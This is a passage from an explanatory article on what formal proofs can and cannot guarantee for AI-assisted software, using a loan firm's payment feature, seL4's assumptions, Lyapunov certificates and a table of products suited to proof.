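As AI takes over the proofs, people's work shifts to the specification, so Ammann's revised thesis includes tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool could show a manager at the loan firm what happens when someone requests minus €50, without the manager having to read Lean. The firm would still need someone who knows the payment business well enough to recognise that a rule is missing.

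### What a proof leaves out

Even a complete specification covers only the software and the assumptions written into the proof. A thief with a stolen password can request the whole balance without breaking the payment rule. If the bank sends the program the wrong balance, the program may overdraw the real account even though the proof is correct.

The seL4 proofs have similar limits. They assume that engineers have configured the system correctly and that devices cannot write directly to memory. Klein and colleagues also warn that their model omits time, so the proof does not rule out an attacker learning secrets from how long operations take. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone, without phishing, other deception of staff, or tampering with suppliers, account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, even perfect proofs for all the world's software would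 not prevent the other 60% to 70%.

Proofs about large neural networks are mostly infeasible. Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, because the system has too many possible states and they interact in complicated ways. The revised thesis proposes looking for certificates instead. A classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as a system settles. Suppose a controller halves *x*, a machine's deviation from its target, every minute. Let *V* = *x*². A minute later, *V* has fallen to (*x*/2)², a quarter of its earlier value. It keeps shrinking, so the deviation does too. For a real machine, finding a suitable *V* may require training another neural network, but checking it is much cheaper. The method only works if engineers can describe the machine's behaviour in equations.

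A firm can also prove the software around the neural network instead of the network itself. Ammann describes systems in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup can take over. The loan firm could let an AI agent propose payments and have the small proved program decide whether to make them. The agent could still pay the wrong person, but it could never move more than the balance. When the provider updates the agent's model, the firm would have to pay for most of its other checks again, but not for this proof, because it doesn't depend on the model.

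### Which firms could use proof soon

The table gives examples of rules that engineers can state precisely and of what would remain uncertain after a proof.

| Product | A rule suited to proof | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software | No payment exceeds the balance | Whether the account holder made the request |
| Shared customer database | Each lender can open only its own applicants' files | Whether a lender's employee leaks a file |
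| Controller for a drug pump | The pump never exceeds the dose limit | Whether the doctor set the right limit |
| Loan screener | The tool never reads an applicant's ethnicity | Whether its refusals are fair |
| Medical chatbot | No prescription goes out without a doctor's approval | Whether its advice suits the patient |

Proof could soon help suppliers of payment software, databases and simple controllers, because one of the main dangers with these products is that they break a clear rule. The best agent in Ye and colleagues' test typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,100 lines of proof per project, which is enough for a small component. A firm without specialists would do better to start with a component that others have already specified and proved, because it is unlikely to notice when a specification leaves out a rule.

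For the loan screener, proof can cover only minor parts of the problem. A tool that never reads an applicant's ethnicity may still infer it from a postcode. The firm would also have to define fairness. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. A tool that predicted repayment perfectly would refuse 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. Equal refusal rates would require refusing some people who would repay or approving some who would not. Engineers can state either goal precisely, but a proof cannot show which one the firm should choose. Ammann's thesis treats such choices as a matter for the people they affect.

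Once the firm has a definition, it can measure past loans by counting. A proof about next year's applicants would have to assume who will apply and who will repay, which the firm does not know. Medical advice is harder still, because the right answer may depend on a symptom the patient did not mention or on research that appeared last month. Nobody can write a complete rule for good advice, so a checker cannot compare the chatbot's answers with one. A loan firm that had proved its payment feature correct would still have to pay the estimated €67,000 a year for people to review the screener's recommendations.
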